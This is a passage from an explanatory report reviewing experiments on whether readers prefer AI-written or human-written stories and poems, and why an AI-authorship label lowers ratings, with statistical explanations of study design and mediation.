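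Neither test included stories known to be by AI, so they don't show how much AI fiction Pangram catches. A magazine editor would need to know that as well as the false-alarm rate. If a magazine received 1,000 stories and AI wrote 50 of them, a false-alarm rate of half a percent would mean that the program wrongly flagged about five of the 950 human stories. One accusation in ten would then be false if it also caught 45 of the AI stories, and one in four if it caught only 15.

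## Do other experiments also find that readers prefer AI fiction?

Some do, but others find no difference or a preference for human writing. Readers rated ChatGPT above four bestselling fantasy novelists in an online test, and narrowly above Alberto Moravia at an Italian library. But German readers felt more absorbed in stories by students than in ChatGPT's, and creative-writing students in the United States strongly preferred trained human writers to AI models given only a prompt.

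Some of this disagreement is probably due to chance, because most of the experiments used only a handful of stories. The experiments also differed in who wrote the human texts, who judged the stories, how the researchers instructed the AI and what readers rated.

### Why more readers would not settle it

All 1,682 readers in Villanova's Study 1 help measure the label effect, because every story appeared under both labels. If ChatGPT's library story is unusually charming, it is equally charming under either label, so the charm cancels out when the researchers subtract the ratings under one label from those under the other. Each of the six stories is in effect a separate test of the label, with about 280 readers.

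The text effect, by contrast, depends on which stories were chosen. Only ChatGPT wrote the library story, so that story's appeal counts entirely in ChatGPT's favour. The experiment compares three ChatGPT stories with three human ones. Even if people and ChatGPT wrote equally good stories on average, ChatGPT would win all three pairs one time in eight, however many readers took part.

Statisticians deal with this by adding a term for each story to the equation for a reader's rating:

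rating = b0 + b1·source + b2·label + b3·(source × label) + u + e

Here e is each reader's own deviation. The new term, u, is how far a story lies above or below the typical story from the same source, and it is the same for all readers of that story. It is called a random term because the model treats the six stories as a random draw from all the stories ChatGPT and human writers might have supplied.

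With k stories from each source and N readers in total, the typical error in the text effect is:

√(2s²/k + 4r²/N)

In this formula, s is the typical size of u and r is the typical size of e. Recruiting more readers shrinks only the second part.

Suppose the average human story scores 100. If the ratings were as spread out as those in *Know Your Author*, r would be about 31. No figure for s has been published, so the next table uses an assumed value of 5, meaning that stories from the same source typically differ from their average by 5 points.

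| Stories from each source | Readers | Error due to readers | Error due to stories | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,682 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 16,820 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 1,682 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 380 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 3.3 |

Using ten times as many stories would more than halve the total error, while the same increase in readers would hardly reduce it. An experiment with only 380 readers and 100 stories from each source would give a better answer than Villanova's did with 1,682 readers.

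ChatGPT's lead in quality was about 6 points on this scale. That is four times the error due to readers, so it is good evidence that people like these three ChatGPT stories more than these three human ones. But it is only 1.4 times the total error, so chance could easily produce a lead this large. The lead would be convincing evidence about stories in general only if stories from the same source differed by less than about 2 points. Matching the themes reduces the error a little, since a dull theme lowers the ratings of both stories in a pair.

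The abstract of *Bot or not* doesn't mention whether Sears and Weisberg included a random term for stories. If they didn't, their result is precise but applies only to the six stories they used. If they did, they had only three stories of each kind to estimate how much stories vary, so the estimate would be very rough.

A different set of stories could change the label effect too, though probably by less. Messingschlager and Appel found that an AI label reduced absorption less for science fiction than for stories set in the present.

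### Experiments with more stories

*I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 stories by people with 100 by ChatGPT. The researchers gave each of 100 German students a topic, such as "a creative saleswoman", and 50 minutes to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words. In September 2023 ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, wrote a story on each of the same topics. The researchers then recruited 380 people through Prolific and gave each person one of the 200 stories at random to rate. The ratings were blind because the study didn't mention AI until its final questions.

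Readers found the students' stories more absorbing, rating them an average of 4.90 out of 7 for narrative transportation, against 4.65 for ChatGPT's. The difference (*d* = 0.21) is close in size to the rough estimate of ChatGPT's lead in absorption at Villanova, but in the opposite direction. Readers enjoyed the two kinds of story about equally and found them equally novel and thought-provoking.

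The absorption result was barely statistically significant. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about four experiments out of 100, and the researchers also tested several other outcomes, which made a chance result more likely. The true *d* could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.4. Each story had only about two readers, so that range already reflects differences between stories. The evidence is weak, but it applies to stories in general, at least those by students and GPT-3.5.

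Appel and colleagues also looked for a cause, using a program that counts different kinds of words. Personal pronouns made up 11.4 percent of the words in the students' stories and 8.9 percent in ChatGPT's. First-person pronouns such as "I" and "my" made up 2.8 percent of the students' words and 0.2 percent of ChatGPT's. The students probably told many more of their stories in the first person.

The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between. It multiplies two numbers:

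- Among the stories that readers received, ChatGPT's had 2.55 percentage points fewer pronouns.
- Each extra percentage point of pronouns went with a rise of 0.07 in absorption.

The product is about 0.18, so pronouns account for roughly 70 percent of the total gap of 0.25. ChatGPT's stories were also shorter, averaging 318 words against 406, but length did not explain a significant part of the gap.

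This doesn't prove that pronouns draw readers in. The researchers randomly assigned readers to stories but didn't control which pronouns each story used. A first-person story may also have a livelier narrator or a more personal plot, and either could be the real cause. A direct test would compare first-person and third-person versions of the same stories, with nothing else changed.

In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos (2026) took 25 Japanese story openings written by professional or amateur writers and prepared four different endings for each. Fifty-eight readers with backgrounds in literature or creative writing ranked the four endings of every story from best to worst without knowing who had written them. The best ending earned 10 points, the second 7, the third 4 and the last 1.

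| Ending | Average points per story |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT and the human author together | 5.80 |
| The human author's original | 5.58 |
| ChatGPT with detailed instructions | 5.38 |
| ChatGPT with no guidance beyond the opening | 5.23 |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was clearly larger than chance would produce. The human endings scored higher than both versions ChatGPT wrote alone, but those differences could be due to chance. The paper concludes that unguided ChatGPT reliably did worse than all the other versions, but its comparisons don't fully support this.

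Scores in the experiment also depended a lot on the individual story. For a given type of ending, the standard deviation across stories was about 0.8 points, more than three times that of the four averages in the table. By a rough calculation, if the experiment had used only three of these stories, unguided ChatGPT would have scored higher than the collaboration about one time in five, reversing the study's clearest result.

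Two features of the design may have helped ChatGPT. It always continued a human opening, so it didn't have to invent the characters or set the tone. Some of the human "endings" came from the early parts of longer works, and Asano and Bastos acknowledge that these could seem to skip over important events.

### Who wrote the human stories

A preference for AI stories over human ones means little unless we know who the human writers were. In Appel's study, ChatGPT's stories did no better than even those by students writing for course credit. Appel and colleagues note that Raffloer and Green (2025) found a different result, with readers enjoying AI's romance and science fiction stories more than those by graduate students.

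Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, took their human stories from earlier social-science research and interventions. Researchers use such stories to influence beliefs, for instance about vaccination, so literary quality is not the stories' main purpose. GPT-4 wrote its own versions from the earlier studies' descriptions and materials. More than 2,000 people took part in three experiments, and Chu and Liu preregistered all three by recording their plans before collecting the data. As at Villanova, some labels were true and others false.

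According to the abstract included in Neuroscience News' *AI-Written Stories Rated Lower Due to Bias, Not Quality*, readers felt less absorbed in ChatGPT's version than in the human one in Study 2, but about equally absorbed in both in Studies 1 and 3. The AI label consistently reduced absorption.

Summaries have exaggerated these results in both directions. Neuroscience News attributes them to bias rather than quality in its headline, although readers in Study 2 found ChatGPT's text less absorbing however it was labeled. In Stuff's *Your favorite story won't be written by AI* (2024), Chu and Liu themselves describe the human stories as generally more transporting across the three experiments, although they found this in only one of them.

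ChatGPT produced only three stories for the project, so each experiment seems to have compared one human story with one ChatGPT story. Study 2 may differ from the other two because its human story was better or its ChatGPT story was weaker. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), Chu comments that "AI does not write like a master writer", but the experiments didn't test this because they didn't include any master writers.

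Lawrence (2025), in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, compared ChatGPT with much more successful writers. His online test used four pieces by ChatGPT and one each by the fantasy novelists Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts, Miles Cameron and Lawrence himself, who have sold about 15 million books between them. ChatGPT wrote the highest-rated piece, and its four pieces had a higher average rating than the novelists' four.

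Lawrence acknowledges that the test wasn't rigorous. About 3,000 people voted on who wrote the first piece, but only 1,129 rated the eighth, and those who stayed to the end may have had different tastes from those who left. The voters also knew that AI had written some of the pieces, so their ratings could reflect their suspicions as well as the writing. The test compares only four pieces by novelists with four by ChatGPT. If the novelists and ChatGPT were equally good at this kind of writing, ChatGPT would have the higher average half the time.

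The novelists were also working in an unfamiliar form. They mostly write long series of novels, but each piece here was about 350 words, according to PC Gamer. Lawrence concedes that such short fiction is not their strength, and several commenters suspected that writers with more practice at it would have done better.

Farrell's comparison with Moravia has the same problem. Moravia was a major novelist, but the comparison used only one of his stories, from 1954. ChatGPT's two stories scored 7.42 and 7.33 out of 10, and Moravia's scored 6.83. Only 18 of the 20 volunteers rated all three, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. Farrell had also prompted ChatGPT to imitate the plot and style of Moravia's story, so ChatGPT's stories relied partly on his work.

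### Expert and lay readers

In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether preferences depend on who judges the writing and how the AI is prepared. They had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and human writers produce passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. The human writers had trained on Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, which are graduate degrees in creative writing. The 159 judges compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them. Some judges were MFA students at leading American universities, and the others were ordinary readers from Prolific.

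When the AI models had only a prompt to work from, the experts strongly preferred the human writers. The odds ratios were 0.13 for writing quality and 0.16 for faithfulness to the author's style, where 1 would mean no preference and lower values favour the human writers. The ordinary readers had no such consistent preference.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT by continuing its training on individual authors' complete works. The experts now preferred the AI passages, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for style. The ordinary readers' opinions also shifted toward the AI passages.

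The much larger figure for style is not surprising, since the task was imitation and the model had trained on everything the author had published. The result for quality is more relevant to the Villanova experiment. The same kind of expert rejected one sort of AI text and favoured another, so "AI fiction" is too broad to judge as a single category. But these passages were short and didn't need a plot that holds together from beginning to end.

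Villanova's readers also came from Prolific, so they are probably more like Chakrabarty's ordinary readers than the experts. Non-expert readers also rated AI poems higher in Porter and Machery's experiment. A panel of MFA students might well have preferred Villanova's human-written stories.

Literary training doesn't always produce that preference, though. Asano and Bastos's readers had backgrounds in literature or writing and did not clearly favour the human endings over ChatGPT's. One of the four authors in Lawrence's test also took part as a reader, and ChatGPT wrote that author's two favourite pieces. Experts may object mainly to certain habits in AI prose, which would be less obvious when ChatGPT continues someone else's story.

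Better prompts seem to help less than fine-tuning. In the Japanese experiment, detailed instructions raised ChatGPT's average score from 5.23 to 5.38, a difference that could be due to chance. The average rose to 5.80 when the human author worked with ChatGPT, but much of the ending was then the author's own. University of Florida's *AI- or Human-Written Scripts?* describes an older experiment in which researchers added metaphors, similes and vivid imagery to a short story by ChatGPT. According to the university's headline, this may make no difference to the audience.

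### Length and older models

In the next table, the experiments are in rough order of when the AI wrote its texts.

| Experiment | AI | Human writers | Which texts readers favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues | GPT-3.5, 2023 | Students | Human for absorption, neither for enjoyment |
| Chu and Liu | GPT-4, by 2024 | Authors of research stories | Human for absorption in one study of three |
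| Asano and Bastos | GPT-4, by mid-2024 | Professionals and amateurs | No clear difference between human and AI endings |
| Farrell | GPT-4o, by January 2025 | Alberto Moravia | AI, by a small margin |
| Lawrence | ChatGPT, 2025 | Four fantasy novelists | AI |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by 2025 | Trained writers | Experts: human over prompted AI, but fine-tuned AI over human |
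| *Bot or not* | ChatGPT, by February 2026 | Not stated | AI, for both quality and absorption |

AI does better in the later experiments, as one would expect if the models were improving. But the human writers, the readers and the tasks also changed between experiments, so the table can't show how much of the trend is due to the models.

Lawrence's test comes closest to a repeated measurement. He had run an earlier version two years before, also with very short pieces, and the human authors did better overall that time. Newer models are the most likely reason the result flipped, but the two tests used different pieces, and so few of them that it could also have been luck.

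Farrell's paper and the Japanese one both came out in 2026, but they describe models from 2024 and early 2025. The students' lead over GPT-3.5, an older model, isn't evidence of a current weakness in AI. None of the experiments in the table used the models available at the end of 2026.

The texts were also short, with a limit of 400 words for Appel's writers and 450 for Chakrabarty's. Farrell's stories were much longer, at roughly 1,300 to 1,800 words, and ChatGPT's still scored slightly higher than Moravia's. That is a little evidence against the idea that AI fiction gets much worse after a page or so, but it comes from only three stories.

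Lawrence was confident in 2025 that human authors would win every time if the test used novellas of 20,000 words. A longer story gives a writer more chances to contradict an earlier detail or lose track of the plot. But Lawrence didn't run that test, because too few people would have read eight novellas, and his prediction was about the models of the time. The results for short pieces can't confirm his prediction or show that ChatGPT's lead would hold in a novel.

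### Quality, absorption and originality

The Villanova readers rated ChatGPT's stories higher on both quality and absorption, but the two don't always go together. In Appel's experiment, the students' stories scored higher on absorption but tied on enjoyment, even though people who felt more absorbed in a story usually enjoyed it more (a correlation of 0.70).

Chu and Liu also measured what they call counterarguing, which is how much a reader mentally picks a story apart and objects to its message. In Studies 1 and 3, readers did this less with ChatGPT's version, even though they were no more absorbed in it. A story that gives readers little to object to may be useful for a health campaign without being a good story.

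Originality could matter more to the comparison, but there is little evidence on it. Asano and Bastos report that the endings written by ChatGPT and the author together came first for quality and last for originality. But the ranking task only asked readers which endings were best. The originality finding comes from two group discussions with seven of the readers, who tended to see these endings as polished and safe but not distinctive. Appel's 380 readers did rate novelty, and gave the students' stories 3.99 and ChatGPT's 4.08, which is no real difference.

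The Japanese readers also disagreed more about the original human endings than about any of the others. Some gave these endings the highest scores in the experiment, while others ranked them very low. The endings written jointly with ChatGPT had the narrowest range of scores. In Appel and colleagues' experiment, the spread of ratings was almost the same for human and AI stories, although the researchers had expected the human stories to divide readers more. The human writers were all students at one university following the same instructions, which may have made their stories unusually alike.

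If human fiction does divide readers more, comparing averages won't show it. A story that everyone rates 5 out of 10 has the same average as one that half the readers rate 8 and the other half rate 2, but only the second has readers who would recommend it.

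## Why might readers rate ChatGPT's stories higher?

Readers probably rate ChatGPT's stories higher partly because they are easier to follow. AI stories tend to follow a single plot in order and explain what it means, and readers may mistake easy reading for good writing. Experiments with poetry and a large comparison of AI and human fiction fit this explanation, but neither tested it directly. Ratings may also be higher because engineers train the models on people's approval, which favours writing that few people dislike. The choice of human stories, the use of paid readers and the short texts may also have helped ChatGPT.

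### Processing ease

*Processing ease*, which psychologists also call processing fluency, is how little effort a text takes to read and understand. Utrecht University's description of a research project on human and AI texts lists vocabulary, coherence and sentence structure among the likely influences on it.

Readers notice how easy or hard a story is to read, but they don't always know why. If Ruth gets through her library story without rereading a sentence, she may credit the writer's skill and rate the story's quality higher. She may also feel more absorbed because nothing interrupted her.

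Suppose ChatGPT's story ends with the man walking home, glad to have learned that it is never too late to put something right. A human writer's version might end with the librarian stamping the book and dropping it on a trolley. Ruth understands the first ending immediately but has to interpret the second, and if she can't, she may decide that the story has no point.

Il Foglio reports that the Villanova study found AI texts easier to understand and often better suited to readers' tastes. In the summary of *Не такі вже й помиї* (2026), on the Ukrainian site 24 Канал, Гайдамашко also writes that the study found simplicity and clear structure to be the reason for the higher ratings. But the abstract of *Bot or not* mentions only ratings of quality and absorption, and guesses about authorship, so Sears and Weisberg more likely proposed simplicity as an interpretation than tested it as a cause.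 Weisberg's comments in The Star about outdated assumptions address why people mistake AI stories for human ones, not why they rate them higher.

### The poetry experiments

The closest test so far used poems. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published two experiments with poems by ten English-language poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky. They collected five poems by each poet and asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to write short poems in the same style. They kept the first five it produced for each poet rather than choosing the best.

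In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by one poet and five AI imitations of that poet, and guessed the origin of each. They were right 46.6 percent of the time. That is only slightly below 50 percent, but over 16,340 guesses the gap is too large to be luck. The five poems that readers least often took for human work were all by human poets. When readers explained their guesses, they said 144 times that a human poem didn't make sense, and 29 times that an AI poem didn't.

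In the second experiment, 696 other people read ten of the poems, five by poets and five by ChatGPT. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on 14 qualities, including overall quality, rhythm, imagery, beauty and originality. The AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality, a Cohen's *d* of 0.67, roughly three times the estimated lead of ChatGPT's stories at Villanova. They also scored higher on every other quality except originality, which showed no clear difference.

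All five AI poems scored higher than all five human poems on overall quality, so one unusually good AI poem or one unusually dull human poem can't explain the result. If the source made no difference, a random ranking would have a 1 in 252 chance of putting all five AI poems on top.

Porter and Machery trace both results to the simplicity of the AI poems. The imitation of Sylvia Plath was plainly about sadness, and the imitation of Walt Whitman was about the beauty of nature. T. S. Eliot's real poem satirizes a now-defunct newspaper and compares its readers to a field of corn. Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* quotes a participant who complained that Eliot's words "DIDNT MAKE SENSE TO ME". Porter and Machery argue that readers liked the poems they understood and, because they expected to like human poetry more, took their enjoyment as a sign that a human had written the poem.

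The ratings support the second half of this account. Readers who were told nothing about the authors were less likely to guess "human" for a human poem than for an AI poem. When Porter and Machery adjusted for how readers had rated the poems, this was no longer true. The best predictor of a "human" guess was a group of ratings for imagery, theme and mood.

The first half, that readers liked the poems because they were simple, has weaker support, because none of the 14 qualities was ease or difficulty. Rhyme is another possible cause. Of all ChatGPT's poems, 89 percent rhymed on every line, compared with 40 percent of the poets', and the AI poems' biggest lead was in rhythm. Readers could have given much the same ratings just because they enjoy a regular beat, which would not help ChatGPT's short stories.

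Readers also had little time to read difficult poems. Porter and Machery paid each participant $2.00 for the second experiment, at a rate of $11.99 an hour, which implies about ten minutes to read ten poems and answer all the questions. With about a minute for each poem, those that need a second reading are at a disadvantage. Porter and Machery note that the complexity of the human poems is part of their appeal and rewards closer study.

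### What AI stories have in common

The best evidence of how human and AI fiction differ comes from *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), which uses a much larger collection of stories. It starts with 10,272 human-written short stories from published books. Google's Gemini model wrote a prompt based on each story, and five AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each wrote stories from the same prompts. After 24 refusals, the collection had 61,608 human and AI stories, averaging about 4,750 words.

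The researchers couldn't read that many stories themselves, so they used AI models to analyse them:

1. GPT-5.1 summarised each story in a standard form, with fields for characters, events, setting and the order of time. This removed most of the original wording.
2. For 100 of the prompts, GPT-5.1 compared the forms for the human story and the five AI stories and noted how they differed.
3. From those notes it proposed multiple-choice questions, such as how often a narrative jumps across time. Three rounds produced 408 questions, and the researchers merged near-duplicates to leave 304. These are the narrative features.
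4. Gemini 3 Flash read each story in full and answered the questions.

When people checked 240 of the answers, they mostly agreed with Gemini. A sorting program that used only the features unrelated to style then separated human from AI stories with a score of 93.2 percent on F1, a measure that takes both misses and false alarms into account. These are some of the differences:

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
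|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices drive the ending | 69% | 46% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| Bodily sensations and metaphors convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The narrator names emotions outright | 8% | 29% |

The human stories also had more flashbacks and more ambiguous endings. The typical AI story should be easier to read because it has fewer plot threads to remember, presents events in order and helps explain its meaning.

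The last two rows do less to explain the higher ratings. The models tend to describe a tight chest and cold sweat where a person might write that a character felt afraid. They state themes explicitly but often leave readers to infer feelings.

Russell and colleagues also didn't ask anyone how much they enjoyed the stories, so their results don't show whether readers like what AI models do. A rough calculation suggests that no single habit could account for the Villanova ratings. On a scale where the average human story scores 100 for quality, ChatGPT's stories scored about 106. AI narrators explain the theme 25 percentage points more often than human ones. For that habit alone to create a 6-point lead in fiction generally, explaining the theme would have to raise a story's rating by 24 points (24 × 0.25 = 6), which would be a very large effect for one feature.

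However, the Villanova stories may have differed more than most. If all three of ChatGPT's stories explained their themes and none of the human ones did, a 6-point gain from doing so would be enough to account for the higher ratings. Anyone with the six texts could check this by answering the same 304 questions about them.

The way the researchers made the prompts may also exaggerate some differences. A prompt that summarises a human story will usually keep the main plot and drop some side plots, so a model working from it starts with a tidier outline than the human author had. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026), a later study of the same collection, compares the five models only with one another, on the grounds that the prompts came from the human stories and the human authors never worked from them.

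### Is AI prose actually easier to read?

AI-generated prose may be harder to read at the sentence level. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that leading models overuse constructions known to slow readers down, including rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns, and relative clauses that omit "that", as in "the book the man borrowed". The effects were smaller in essays than in conversations and varied between models, and the results don't cover fiction.

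In the Macau Daily Times, Chu and Liu report that AI stories had longer sentences and paragraphs than human ones, but also strong links between ideas. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation* (2024) also found that models' stories used more complex language and were less novel and surprising, yet non-experts rated them as more creative.

Readers may care more about following the plot than about sentence length, which would reconcile these results. Ruth might read a long sentence easily if she already knows why the man is in the library. But anyone testing the theory then needs to specify in advance which kind of ease matters. Otherwise, high ratings for a simple story would count as support, and so would high ratings for a complicated story with a clear plot.

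An easy story can also fail to draw readers in. In the University of Florida's account of the research, Chu says AI is good at consistent, logical writing but weaker at telling engaging stories. The German readers in Appel and colleagues' experiment felt more absorbed in students' stories than in ChatGPT's, possibly because the students used more personal pronouns. If ChatGPT's stories absorbed readers more in the Villanova experiment because they were easier to read, some other factor must have outweighed that advantage in the German one.

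### Training on people's approval

Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University who was not involved in the Villanova research, offers a different explanation in Il Foglio. He thinks the models learn to behave like an average, agreeable person who appeals to almost everyone. Preference training, the second stage of training, could cause this.

In a common version, engineers use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a second program, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score, r. The scores should predict the choices:

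probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

The engineers then adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to:

old probability × e^(r/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. When β is small, even a slight advantage in score can change the model's behaviour a lot.

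Suppose ten people judge two endings for the library story. Everyone gives the tidy ending 6 out of 10. Four people love the strange ending and give it 10, but the other six give it 4. Those six choose the tidy ending, so the reward model learns to score it about 0.4 higher. If the language model wrote the two endings equally often before training and β is 0.1, it will write the tidy one about 98 percent of the time afterward, even though only 60 percent of people preferred it.

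This example shows how a model could learn to avoid what most people mildly dislike, even if a minority loves it. But the numbers are invented, companies combine several training methods, and many of the answers people compare have nothing to do with fiction.

The explanation also has a gap, because the strange ending in this example has the higher average rating, 6.4 against 6, and would have won in an experiment like Villanova's. Writing that offends few people gets a higher average only if avoiding low ratings raises the average more than losing enthusiastic ones lowers it. Sears and Weisberg's data could show whether this happened. If Jones is right, ChatGPT's stories should have received fewer very low ratings than the human stories, and perhaps fewer very high ones.

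*StoryScope* provides some indirect support. Human stories were on average 22 percent further from the centre of their own group than AI stories, so the AI stories were more alike. The human story was also the most unusual of the six versions for 57.8 percent of the prompts, compared with the 16.7 percent expected by chance. The 57.8 percent figure probably overstates the difference, because the collection has five AI stories for every human one, which gives an AI story more chances to resemble another.

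This similarity may come from the first stage of training, which teaches a model to predict what usually comes next, rather than from preference training. In Stuff, Chu and Liu compare the appeal of predictable stories to that of composite photographs showing a population's average face. Researchers could separate the effects of the two stages by comparing stories the same model writes before and after preference training.

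There is also some evidence that ordinary readers like more distinctive AI writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned ChatGPT on the works of individual authors. This should have made the model's style less average, yet ordinary readers' opinions shifted in its favour. Broad, inoffensive writing may therefore please many people without being what they like most.

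### Other possible reasons

The human stories may have been weak. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* shows how much this can matter with a different kind of text. It compares ten pairs of human and AI texts that resemble survey answers. Readers saw no difference in quality in six pairs, preferred the human text in one and preferred the AI text in the other three, where the human text was informal, with typos and incomplete sentences.

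Someone who drew three of those ten pairs at random would have a 53 percent chance of getting at least one AI win and no human win. A small set could therefore easily suggest a general preference for AI, even though most of the ten pairs were ties. Published stories should have fewer typos than survey answers, but a slow opening or a confusing ending could have the same effect as typos. Matching the themes, as the Villanova researchers did, doesn't make the writers equally skilled.

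This explanation can overlap with how easy the stories were to read. If the human stories were good but difficult, their low ratings would reflect both the researchers' choice of stories and the effort of reading them.

Payment may also have contributed to the Villanova result. People who earn a fixed fee for a task have a reason to finish quickly, and will probably be less patient with a story that needs rereading. But Farrell's library volunteers and the readers of Lawrence's blog, in the test that PC Gamer reported, also favoured AI without being paid, so payment isn't necessary for such a result.

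Short texts could favour ChatGPT because a single tidy plot is an advantage when there is little room for anything else. Lawrence thinks shorter stories are harder to tell well. If short lengths hurt human writers' stories more than AI models' stories, the gap should narrow as stories get longer. *StoryScope*'s AI stories had the same tidy plots at almost 5,000 words, but without reader ratings we can't tell whether people find such plots dull at that length.

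### An experiment to separate the explanations

To test whether ease of processing affects ratings, researchers would need to take many stories by people and by ChatGPT, make their meaning more or less explicit, and see whether the ratings change. The University of Florida experiment that added imagery to a ChatGPT story used a similar method, but it changed only the style of one story.

Suppose the researchers used 30 stories from each source. Editors would make the human stories more explicit by adding a line about the theme, putting events in order and cutting a subplot. They would make ChatGPT's stories less explicit by making the opposite changes. They would also edit a second version of every story about as much without changing its explicitness, because any rewriting might improve or spoil a story. Each reader would get one version without being told who wrote it.

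Besides rating quality and absorption, the readers would rate how easy the story was and answer a few questions about what happened in it. The researchers would also record how long each page took. The different explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What the researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Processing ease | Explicit human stories become easier and gain ratings, while less explicit ChatGPT stories lose them |
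| Broad appeal | ChatGPT's stories get fewer very low ratings, even when the two kinds are equally easy |
| Weak human stories | ChatGPT's lead shrinks or disappears with a wider or stronger selection of human stories |
| Paid readers | The lead is larger among people paid a fixed fee than among volunteers |
| Short texts | The lead shrinks as the stories get longer |

Comparing two versions of the same story, as Study 1 did with its labels, makes the result depend much less on which stories were chosen. If ratings varied as much as in the earlier estimates, about 420 readers for each kind of version would give an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect. The four kinds of version would need about 1,680 readers, almost exactly as many as Study 1 had. The comparisons in the last two rows of the table would need more groups, so they would work better as separate experiments.

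Direct measures of ease are essential because the explicit human stories could get higher ratings without being faster to read or easier to understand. In that case, processing ease would not explain the gain, and readers might simply enjoy a story with a clear lesson.

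## Why do readers mark a story down when told that an AI wrote it?

Readers seem to think less of a story when they believe an AI wrote it because they find it less authentic. This explanation has the most evidence, but "authentic" could mean several things. Readers may assume that an AI story took no effort, or that nobody ever felt what it describes. Some may disapprove of machines writing fiction, a possibility that researchers have hardly tested.

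The drop is fairly well established. The human label raised ratings by about 3 percent in the Villanova experiment, and an AI label consistently reduced readers' absorption in Chu and Liu's experiments. A much larger project found a bigger effect, and its researchers then spent over a year trying to eliminate it.

### The Michigan experiments

Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024, and reported them in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. The University of Michigan, Justin Berg's university, announced the results in January 2026 in *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. In a typical experiment, participants recruited through Prolific each read one short text by ChatGPT. The researchers told some readers that an AI had written it and others that "a participant in a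 prior study" had. The text was the same under both labels, and the supposed human author was not presented as anyone special.

*The authenticity penalty*, a trade summary of the project, reports that the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 percent (Cohen's *d* = 0.24). The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments. The average drop is about twice the 3 percent found in the Villanova experiment, but the Villanova estimate is less precise. If the Villanova ratings were as spread out as those in *Know Your Author*, the estimate would typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points, so the true effect there could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 6 percent.

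Manav Raj told Dolan that the team tried to "break" the effect. These were the main attempts:

| What the researchers varied | What happened to the penalty |
|---|---|
| First or third person, poetry or prose, emotional tone | No consistent change |
| Human characters, or aliens, animals and robots | Changes that differed between two experiments |
| Asking readers to judge artistry, or quality and coherence | No clear change |
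| Articles about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities | No clear change |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture | Larger in one experiment, unchanged in the repeats |
| Saying that a person wrote the text with AI | About the same as for AI alone |

The final experiment replaced ChatGPT's texts with five winning stories from a *Writer's Digest* competition. Among 1,572 readers, the AI label lowered a story's appeal by 0.393 points, and a label crediting a person working with AI lowered it by 0.390. Since people wrote these stories, the label doesn't lower appeal by helping readers notice weak AI prose.

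"No clear change" is weaker evidence than it sounds in some rows. The experiment with the articles divided 1,526 people among eight groups of about 190. If one article had halved the penalty, *d* would have changed by 0.12, which is less than the typical error of about 0.15. The researchers can therefore rule out that an article eliminated the penalty, but not that it reduced the penalty modestly.

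The early results of Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) show that a single experiment can mislead. In the March 2023 version of *Art-ificial Intelligence*, they reported that the AI label made no meaningful difference to short stories but hurt emotional poems in the first person. They suggested that readers object to AI authorship when a text seems distinctly human. They withdrew that version in June 2024. In one of the later experiments, which used stories that were identical except for being in the first or third person, the AI label lowered the ratings and the change of person made no reliable difference.

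### Authenticity

Eight of the experiments asked readers how authentic the writing seemed. Raj and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, the method that Appel and colleagues applied to pronouns, to split the label's effect in two:

total effect (−0.327) ≈ effect through authenticity (−0.292) + everything else (−0.034)

By this estimate, authenticity accounts for almost 90 percent of the penalty. What remains is small enough to be chance.

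The researchers could randomize the labels but not how authentic a story felt. A reader who dislikes a story for any reason may also call it inauthentic, so the two ratings could move together without one causing the other. In some experiments, other ratings accounted for the penalty just as well. In the one that varied first and third person, adjusting for any one of perceived effort, emotional response, meaningfulness or humanness also removed the penalty. These ratings can't each be a separate cause of the whole effect. More likely they overlap, and readers who think less of a story rate it lower on everything.

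Raj and colleagues favour authenticity as the explanation because it helped account for the lower ratings in every experiment that measured it. But if some readers take "authentic" to mean "made by a person", then calling an AI-labelled story less authentic comes close to repeating the label. A fuller explanation would identify what readers think these stories lack.

### Effort

People often judge the quality of a thing by how much work they think went into it, a habit that psychologists call the effort heuristic. *Know Your Author* tested it on two stories of about 200 words, both by Anthropic's Claude. Readers who saw a human label estimated that the author had spent 148 minutes on the story. Those who saw an AI label estimated 6 minutes, and those with no label 75. (These are geometric means, which stop a few enormous guesses from dominating.)

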